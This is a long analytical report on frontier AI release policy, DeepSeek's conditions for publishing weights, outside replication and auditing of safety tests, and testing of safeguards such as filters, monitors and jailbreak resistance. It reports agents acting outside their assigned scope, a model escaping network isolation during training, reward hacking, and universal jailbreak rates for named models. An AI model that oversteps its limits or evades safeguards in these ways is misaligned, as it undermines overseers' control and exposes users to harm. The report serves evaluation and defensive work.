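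The word "reliably" matters because customers use agents so much. If an agent left its scope once in 1,000 tasks and customers ran a million tasks a day, it would commit about 1,000 breaches a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tasks without a breach. The tasks must also give the agent a reason to stray, such as a locked file that it could open with somebody else's password.

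Both decisions rested on what OpenAI's own models did in tests. GPT-6 Astra could still have written the same exploits if a rival's model had beaten it on every cyber benchmark, and GPT-6.1 Astra would still have strayed outside its scope if it had come first in every public ranking. Competition affects how much OpenAI loses by delaying a model, which may tempt the company to release it early, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves.

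By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and again reserved the wider cyber functions for approved customers. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak covered GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but no GPT-6.1 version. Releasing a newer model doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the behaviour that held up GPT-6.1 Astra. Results for both models on the same scope tests would be much better evidence.

### Why open weights are the hard case

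Almost every limit in the table depends on the provider running the model, so it no longer holds once the weights are public. Withdrawing the model then affects only the provider's own service. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 commentary, gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually removed, but copies still circulate widely.

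Since publication is permanent, it can be worth waiting even when a model is probably safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and that publishing it would then cause 120 units of harm. The provider could first offer the model only through its own website for three months. If that trial has an 80% chance of revealing the ability, waiting prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.8 × 120 = 9.6 units of harm, leaving out harm during the trial, which filters and withdrawal would limit. Waiting is worthwhile if three months of open release are worth less than 9.6 units, or 3.2 a month.

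The result depends heavily on the 80% chance that the trial would reveal the problem. If that chance is only 20%, waiting prevents 2.4 units of harm, and the break-even value falls to 0.8 a month. A low chance is realistic for some dangers, because customers of a hosted service use the model with its filters on and can't retrain it freely. The provider can learn more by attacking and retraining the model without its filters before publishing it.

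### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its downloadable models, published conditions for future releases. The four risk areas in its policy summary are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

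Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the system card (technical description) of DeepSeek's v3.2 model in December 2025. It added that v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

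Under its new policy, DeepSeek assesses the risk of publishing a model's weights separately from the risk of serving the model through its website and API. Approval for the hosted service doesn't carry over to the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). A customer might therefore be able to use a future model on DeepSeek's servers but not install it. DeepSeek hasn't named any model that it will keep closed.

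DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) emphasises that an overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine these levels. A model could be mediocre at mathematics and chemistry and still reach the highest level for cyberattacks.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
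|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations and committee approval, with staged release considered |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a sufficient, documented margin of safety |

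A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The margin of safety is the distance between that line and the residual risk, and it is useful only when it is larger than the likely error in the risk estimate. For example, if DeepSeek set the limit at a 1% chance of a severe event and estimated the chance at 0.2%, an error of a factor of ten could mean that the true chance was 2%, twice the limit.

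Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it in all four areas without the hosted service's safeguards. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that this is because those safeguards don't come with the weights. Without the service's filters, the model still refuses what it learned to refuse in training. A user with the weights can train those refusals away too, so the test should include a version retrained to comply.

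凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three kinds of evaluation that DeepSeek runs: tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the mitigations work. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted agent, whose provider controls its training, but less useful for published weights, because a malicious user can retrain a model to deceive. When assessing misuse, DeepSeek should give much more weight to what a model can do without mitigations than to how it normally behaves.

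If DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises the policy and must approve any publication of weights at L2 or above. Its members come from management, safety, legal, policy, modelling, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary, so most of them work for the company that wants to release the model. 刘's report ends with a similar doubt about whether companies will keep their safety promises when those conflict with commercial interests.

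Outsiders will find it hard to check the committee's work. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. The policy requires internal documentation of the margin, which could help a regulator or auditor with access to the file. A requirement to publish at least the test results and the size of the margin would let others challenge the decision.

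### A trigger that depends on other companies' models

DeepSeek avoids an overall ranking, but it still has to rank its model against rival models in each risk area. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes L1 as a comparison on benchmarks of the same kind. The problems with harnesses, refusals and small samples can therefore affect the level DeepSeek assigns.

The line between L1 and L2 is easier to test, because DeepSeek can download the strongest open-weight model, run it in the same harness as its own and retrain it not to refuse. To tell L2 from L3, the company needs to know what the leading closed models can do. If it tests them through their public services, filters and refusals will hide some of their abilities, and DeepSeek might place its own model at L3 too early. If it uses the scores that rivals publish, and those came from a carefully tuned harness, its model would look further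 behind and might stay at L2, where the policy doesn't explicitly require a documented margin. The best cyber models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber, are open only to approved customers, so DeepSeek probably can't test them at all.

Chance alone could decide a close case. Suppose DeepSeek's model scores 64% on a 600-question test and the leading closed model scores 67%. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the two could be equally capable. A cautious rule would place a model at L3 unless it scores clearly below the frontier, which here means more than 5 points below.

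A model's level can also fall without any change to the model. If a rival releases a much stronger closed system, a model at L3 may no longer match the frontier and can drop to L2. If another company publishes the weights of a stronger model, a model at L2 can drop to L1, where the policy doesn't call for red-line analysis. This makes some sense, since attackers who can download a better model have less use for DeepSeek's. But one company that carelessly publishes its weights could loosen the conditions for everyone who follows such a rule.

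The comparison mostly decides how much scrutiny a model gets. At L3, the decision to publish depends on the red line, which describes the model's own risk. DeepSeek could keep that part of the policy and replace the comparison with a written description of the ability that triggers red-line analysis, such as breaking into a hardened system without human help. OpenAI and Anthropic define most of their thresholds this way. DeepSeek could then decide whether a model needs red-line analysis without first finding out how capable Claude Mythos is.

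### The argument over open release

DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, arguing that they support research and economic innovation, make AI more transparent and strengthen society's defences. Companies also value being able to run a model on their own machines, adapt it and combine it with other suppliers' products. Exame lists this flexibility among the reasons businesses have adopted Chinese models.

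The best safety argument for open models is that more people can examine them. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) says that independent assessments by the wider community help the company anticipate and reduce risk. For example, Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, recently assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements over earlier versions, with results close to those of leading closed models in several areas. It also found cases where the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the firm's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, points out that researchers have less access to the inner workings of closed models. His company stands to benefit from more outside assessment, but he is right about access.

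Critics reply that the scrutiny comes too late. Transformer argues that anyone can easily remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, and that current techniques can't do much to prevent misuse after that. If Fangcun had found a dangerous ability in DeepSeek's model instead of a tendency to ignore restrictions, DeepSeek could have fixed the next version, but anyone could have kept the old one. Running a model locally and changing its settings also helps attackers. Transformer acknowledged in December 2025 that there were few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, although people had reported some cyberattacks. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that later, more capable models will be safe, and providers have no logs that would show misuse on private hardware.

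The two sides disagree less about models that are far from any dangerous threshold, since publishing the weights of such a model brings the benefits of openness at little risk. For a model near a threshold, a provider can get much of the same scrutiny by giving several independent teams the weights under secure conditions before it decides whether to publish. The drawback is that a small company that wants to adapt the model, or a student who wants to study it, would have to wait for the results or use a weaker model. But the provider can still publish the weights later, and it can't take them back once they are public.

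### Models that stay inside the company

Keeping a model from the public doesn't stop its developer from using it. OpenAI could decide not to release GPT-6.1 Astra and still keep its weights, and a release decision alone doesn't determine how staff may use the model. A company might use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments or help build its successor.

This became a public issue in November 2026. On 25 November, 刘's outlet, the Chinese business news service Yicai, asked in a headline whether talk of models too powerful to release was a warning or marketing. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they can't test an unreleased model and a company may benefit from a reputation for having something too powerful to sell. But the incidents OpenAI itself reported gave people a practical reason to care. The model that got around its network isolation on 20 September was still in training,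 so restrictions on customers could not have prevented that incident.

Internal use is safer than public use in some ways. The employer knows its few users and can keep complete logs, and strangers with criminal aims can't sign up. But staff may give a model far more access than a customer could. At OpenAI, where internal models can connect to the code repositories, an agent that acted outside its assigned scope could affect the software used to train or monitor other models.

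OpenAI responded in a post on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Unlike a delayed launch, a pause in training affects what happens inside the company. Other measures that also work inside a company include network limits, spending caps and human approval for actions that are hard to undo.

Anthropic responded by slowing development of its next model. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that developers consider a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, so that abilities do not grow faster than people can control. On its own, Anthropic's pause in general releases could widen the gap between what its staff can use and what the public can examine. But Anthropic has also postponed training until January, which holds back the next internal model.

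DeepSeek's policy aims to cover a model's whole life cycle, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the policy assigns levels to models that DeepSeek has developed but not released. However, its two release channels are published weights and a service for customers, so DeepSeek's own engineers might keep using a model that failed the L3 conditions for publishing weights. To close that gap, a provider can treat its staff as another group of users, record the tools and permissions they give the model, and require approval for internal use as it does for a launch.

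## Independent replication of the evidence

Providers usually decide whether to restrict or release a model based on tests that their own staff designed, ran and interpreted. The staff know the model better than outsiders do, but their employer wants to sell it. Someone without a stake in the launch can check such a test before a customer or government relies on it.

### Three ways to check a claim

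Re-analysing the provider's logs is the check that takes the least effort. A second team reads the transcripts, scores them again and recalculates the result. It may find arithmetic mistakes, successes from reward hacking, or failed runs that the provider left out of the total. But the team has only the provider's runs, so it can't tell how the model would have done with a better harness.

In a re-run, the team runs the same model on the same tasks with the same harness and collects new transcripts. If the provider was lucky, or published only its best batch of runs, the new result will probably differ. A re-run also exposes poor documentation, because the team has to ask for any setting the provider left out.

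The most demanding check is to test the same claim with a new method. If a provider used written questions to show that its model gives novices little help in a laboratory, the second team could watch novices work with and without the model. This might show that the questions were a poor measure of the danger. But a different result is harder to interpret because the two tests differ in so many ways.

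| Error in the original test | Re-analysing the logs | Re-running the test | Using a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or scoring | Can catch it | Can catch it if the team checks the scoring | Can catch it |
| Lucky or selected runs | Can catch it only if the logs are complete | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Weak harness or small budget | May give hints | Repeats it | Can catch it |
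| Faulty task or environment | May give hints | Repeats it | Can catch it |

UK AISI's newest cyber range has a flaw that would also affect a second team's results if that team reused the range. The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router allowed connections from outside to pass as internal ones. A model could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that face the internet. Somebody reading the transcripts might notice the forged connections, and a team that built its own range would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

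The router made the attack easier than UK AISI intended, but other conditions may have limited the models' performance. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that UK AISI said better harnesses or larger budgets could improve the results, which it considers a lower bound on what the models can do. A re-run can't show which effect was larger.

Re-running a test would be much cheaper than building a new one. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it cost $168. It makes sense to check the logs and re-run the existing test first, and to save a new test for claims that would be dangerous to get wrong.

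### A replication from start to finish

Suppose the provider of the software-maintenance agent reports that the agent takes over a simulated hospital network in about 30% of attempts when its safeguards are off. The provider chose its safeguards based on this result and asks an outside team to replicate it.

Replicators begin by writing down the claim and the result that would contradict it. The claim needs to be specific enough to test, such as an agent's success rate on a named network with a fixed token budget, rather than "the agent is reasonably safe." *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the materials needed to check it. For a claim about refusal rates, those materials include the prompts, the judge's instructions,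 the scoring rules and the exact model version.

Next, the provider identifies the model version and the safeguards that are switched on. This claim is about capability, so the team needs the filters off. To replicate a claim about the safeguards, the team would need the safeguards set exactly as they are for customers. Providers often give testers an early version and release a later one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they test and check it against the one on sale.

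The two sides then agree on the harness, the token budget, the number of runs and the reasons for discarding a run, because settling these afterwards would let either side favour the choices that suit it. Results from an agent with web access are harder to replicate because the web changes daily. For one evaluation, Anthropic used a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents that people had checked, so that a later team could give the model the same pages.

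The team also needs high usage limits and access to the same model version for long enough to repeat a failed run, even if the provider has released a newer model. The contract should stop the provider from reading or keeping the test prompts without permission, because it could otherwise train its next model on them.

During the runs, the team saves every transcript and records refusals and technical errors separately from failures. The provider's engineers can repair a broken connection, but they shouldn't see scores as they come in. When the runs are finished, the team compares the success rates, calculates the uncertainty and reads a sample of transcripts from both tests.

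Finally, the team publishes the claim, the version, the settings, the number of runs and the result. It holds back working exploits and anything else that would help an attacker. The provider gets a chance to correct factual errors, but the team decides the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

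### How many runs a replication needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that matters. Suppose the provider would tighten its safeguards if the agent's success rate were 60% instead of 30%. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal groups of runs, the standard approximation is:

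n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)²

Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The result is about 42 runs per group, or per model when comparing two models. Fisher's exact test is stricter and needs about 49.

With ten runs per model, as in UK AISI's comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the chance of detecting a difference this large is about 26%. Smaller differences need far more runs, such as about 390 runs per model to tell 50% from 60%.

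A second team can't make up for a small original test by adding runs of its own. If the provider made only ten runs, the chance of detecting the difference stays at roughly one half, so the team should ask the provider for more runs or make both sets itself. But if the question is only whether the agent can take over the network at all, ten runs are plenty, because an agent with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

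This many runs can take weeks when tasks are long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so 42 such runs would take about 27 days one after another and cost roughly $7,000. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, so the same number of runs would take about 75 days and cost roughly $18,000. To finish within a week, a team would need to run at least four copies of the range in parallel for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

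### When the results disagree

Suppose the provider's test produced 13 successes in 42 runs (31%) and the second team's produced 25 (60%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time, so the teams should look for a cause.

If a provider and an outside team get different results, they can first confirm that they used the same model version, safeguards and scoring rules. If they used different harnesses, each team can then run the other's. If both teams get about 30% with the provider's harness and about 60% with the outside team's, the harness explains the gap. If each team keeps getting its original result with either harness, the cause is more likely to be the access route or the way they score.

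The higher rate is a more useful estimate of what an attacker could get from the agent than the 45% average, provided that somebody has read the transcripts and ruled out reward hacking. Averaging is even less suitable for claims about safeguards, because one reliable attack counts for more than five other teams' failure to find it.

While the teams investigate, the provider can check whether both results lead to the same decision under the break-even rule. If they do, it can act on that decision. Otherwise, it can keep the stricter safeguard in the meantime, which also gives it a reason to help settle the question.

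### How much access testers need

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that they believe match the Code's different standards. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

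| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send queries, read the reasoning, use versions without refusal training, switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Retrain on the tester's own data, control the sampling, see the probability of each token and the filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
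| AL3 (white-box) | Examine and change the model's internal states, retrain it with custom objectives, inspect the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might be enough for a minor update. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when the release depends on the result. Retraining the model helps a team find abilities that refusals hide, and token probabilities let the team estimate some results with fewer samples.

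The levels don't correspond exactly to the three kinds of check. Re-analysing logs requires the fewest resources, but full transcripts are available only at AL3, which also includes access to the model's internal states. A provider could instead give a trusted team the transcripts and keep the team's other access at AL1. This would allow re-analysis with little extra risk to the weights.

Providers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who sees token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Leaked notes on how to retrain away the model's refusals would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry one firm's methods to another, even unintentionally. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long test can delay a launch or produce results for a version the provider has already changed.

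Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of everything an evaluator opens. The weights can stay on the provider's servers. Their argument is plausible for AL2, which they consider within reach now. It is less certain for AL3, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that runs evaluations inside protected hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

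None of the security arguments is a reason to keep black-box tests short. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, a team can run its existing tests but can seldom design a new one or repeat a failed one. The main obstacle to longer testing is the launch date, which the provider sets.

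### How much confidence an audit can give

Besides knowing what access testers received, readers of their report need to know how far to trust its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Run their own tests for weeks or a few months, read documents, interview key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
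| AAL-2 (moderate) | Reproduce a sample of internal tests over several months, compare policy with practice | Cherry-picked results, careless safety work | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
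| AAL-4 (very high) | Add hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors begin replicating the provider's own tests at AAL-2. At AAL-1, they largely rely on the provider's account of how it trained and tested the model. A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a certain ability, which is much weaker than a finding that the ability is absent.

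The higher levels also cover more of the company. An AAL-1 audit examines one system, so it may leave out a more capable model that only staff can use. An AAL-3 audit includes internal deployments, such as the connected models at OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the paper's description of what AAL-1 misses is still useful to a government deciding whether a short outside test is enough.

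### Claims that nobody outside can check

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. For example, a full test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might contain useful instructions for making one. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and tie the strength of each claim to the evidence that others can see.

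| Tier | When it applies | What researchers disclose | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (public) | Publication adds no significant risk | Everything needed to re-run the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| T2 (controlled) | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | Materials for approved reviewers, and a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
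| T3 (restricted) | Even confidential review isn't possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only |

Under the T3 rule, researchers have to weaken any claim that outsiders can't check. They can report that an internal test found no sign of a dangerous ability, but they can't conclude from it that the model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that the evidence supports release. This removes much of the benefit of needless secrecy, because a company can't use evidence it labels T3 to justify a launch.

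The rule weakens claims about the worst dangers most, because tests for those dangers are the hardest to share. A careful company with a sound but secret biology test would be worse off than one with a mediocre public test. But readers can't tell whether a secret test is sound, and the company can raise its evidence to T2 by letting a few cleared reviewers see it. Government testers with security clearance could already fill that role.

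The proposal covers conference papers, so a provider's release documents don't have to follow it. Even a relatively open release can fall short of its standard. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside groups including UK AISI ran their own evaluations. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety claims.

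A government could apply the T3 rule only to claims that a model is safe. It wouldn't relax a safeguard because of an unchecked safety claim, but it could still impose a temporary one in response to an unchecked warning, because a false warning usually does less harm than a false claim of safety.

### What companies promise and allow

Few companies promise to let outsiders replicate their tests. Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published safety policies on this as a separate criterion.

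| Commitment in the policy | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside replication of capability tests | Anthropic | OpenAI, Amazon | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | G42, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, Cohere |
| Outside replication of safeguard tests | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42, Cohere | The other eight |
| No interference with outside findings | None | None | None | All twelve |

Even the best-scoring commitments leave the company a good deal of discretion. OpenAI, for example, promises outside tests of its safeguards if it considers them necessary and good testers are available. The last row matters most for anyone reading a favourable outside report, because under every policy the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

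Companies' practice on outside testing is sometimes better than their policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected details of outside testing for its AI Safety Index in late 2025, partly by surveying the companies. It found no details for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, three of the eight companies in the index. Anthropic's time limit in the table comes from Charnock and colleagues.

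| Company | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version of the model | Evaluators can publish after company review |
| OpenAI | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Version without refusal training or filters | Company review for tests before release, none for independent tests of the released model |
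| Google DeepMind | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Filters off | Company staff write the report |
| xAI | Over 5 weeks | Version without refusal training or filters | Evaluators can publish after company review |
| Z.ai | Not stated | Version without refusal training or filters | Evaluators can publish after release without approval |

None of these goes beyond AL1 in model access. Twenty business days is four weeks, so only xAI clearly exceeded the Code's norm, and it didn't name its evaluators. Charnock and colleagues wrote a few months later that no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's answer. The table describes models from 2025, and some companies have shared more in particular cases. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI) details of how their filters work.

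An evaluator that depends on a provider for access, and sometimes for payment, has a reason not to upset it. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers. A company that dislikes a critical report can choose a different evaluator next time without breaking any promise. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

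Outside groups can test released models without the developer's permission. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also does private evaluations for AI developers, launched a public tracker of safety tests in December. According to its own press release, the company pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and lets others reuse the results. NVIDIA, which also develops models, helped create 12 of the 17 benchmarks. Outside tests like these also come after the release decision, and the testers have to work through the public version's filters.

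### The dispute over UK AISI's access

A government tester depends less on providers for money, but it can still lose access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It therefore relies on their goodwill.

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's account of the report. An unnamed US official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing them with partners. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6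 Astra before its release, and its director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named Gemini 4 Argon but didn't list every model, so his statement didn't establish whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

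Press accounts differ on how binding the original policy was. Mint describes a request, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order. The difference has limited importance for a tester, since a company with no duty to share its model can comply with either. Narayan was cautious about how long the new arrangement would last, saying in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

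The US had a reasonable security argument for testing first, especially with models that can find flaws in government systems. But if each government needed 20 business days, testing in sequence would take eight weeks, and a provider in a hurry might skip the second test. The governments could save time by testing in parallel under the same security rules, with the US receiving urgent findings first.

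A provider that makes a release depend on replication should also decide in advance what happens if the second tester loses access. It could name a substitute, such as CAISSI or a private evaluator with suitable security, and keep the stricter safeguards until the substitute has finished testing.

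## Testing and monitoring safeguards

A provider has to test its safeguards before release, because afterwards anyone with an account can look for weaknesses in them. A capability score can't replace these tests, since it stays the same whichever filter the provider puts in front of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two filter systems that Anthropic tested on the same model, Claude Opus 4. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, needed 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak in one of them. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found none in the other, although experts outside the programme did.

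### Each safeguard alone, then all together

The software-maintenance agent from the earlier examples has trained refusals, a filter, a fixed list of addresses it may contact, and a monitor. If testers attack all these safeguards at once, the refusals may stop most harmful requests without the filter's help, making a poor filter look good. To test the filter alone, testers can use a version of the model without refusal training. They can test the address list by telling the agent to contact a server that isn't on it, and the monitor by instructing an agent to misbehave.

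The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing safeguards individually finds weak components earlier and more precisely, while testing them together can reveal failures between components that each work properly. Anthropic's older filter had this second kind of failure. It screened requests with one classifier and replies with another, and attackers found ways to make the request and the reply each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request. Red-teamers then found less than half as many serious failures per thousand attempts, and the filter used 50% more compute.

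Combined tests also show whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a formula for layers that can share a fault, for example because the provider trained them on the same data. Let γ be the largest plausible chance that such a fault disables all of them. If the layers otherwise fail independently, then:

chance that every layer misses ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the layers' miss rates)

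If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, the product of their miss rates is 0.1%. If γ is 2%, the bound is about 2.1%, and a fourth layer with the same miss rate only lowers it to 2.01%. The provider would gain more by making the layers less alike. Anthropic's results support this. The errors of a text classifier and a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, overlapped less than the errors of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

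### The attacker and the budget

The result of a safeguard test depends heavily on who attacks and how long they keep trying. Eslamimehr sent 84 test cases once each to ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the models rarely complied with harmful requests in the answers that automated judges could score. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro against 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques and found many universal jailbreaks. One careless attempt and a systematic search are both realistic, so a provider needs to say which its safeguards are meant to stop.

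Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four providers' models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
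|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

This is one of the few informative comparisons between providers' safeguards, because the attacks were the same and the gap is very large. The automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also labelled, but errors of that size can't explain a difference between 385 and zero. The test doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has the stronger safeguards. The dollar figures are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

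*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a paper on the misuse of agents, proposes a way to include the attacker's budget in the result. It treats an attack as a series of attempts that ends at the first jailbreak or when the attacker has used up a fixed number of strategies, each with a fixed number of turns. A provider could then report that a given kind of attacker has, say, a 5% chance of success within 50 strategies.

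A finding of zero jailbreaks should be read with the same care. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but it used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the model's replies. UK AISI's experts did find a universal jailbreak in that model's cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but a skilled team that can adapt its attack is also harder to defend against than a fixed list of attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, which makes the risk estimate more conservative.

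### What zero successes can prove

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which 300 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A 1% success rate is still dangerous when a program can repeat the attack cheaply, so the provider may need to show that the rate is much lower. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

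The bound applies only to attackers like those in the test. Failures by 300 students are weak evidence of what a professional red team could do. The attempts must also be independent. If one person tries 30 small variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations on an idea tend to fail together, the test contains closer to ten independent attempts than 300, and the upper bound for ten is 26%.

### Published results for classifiers

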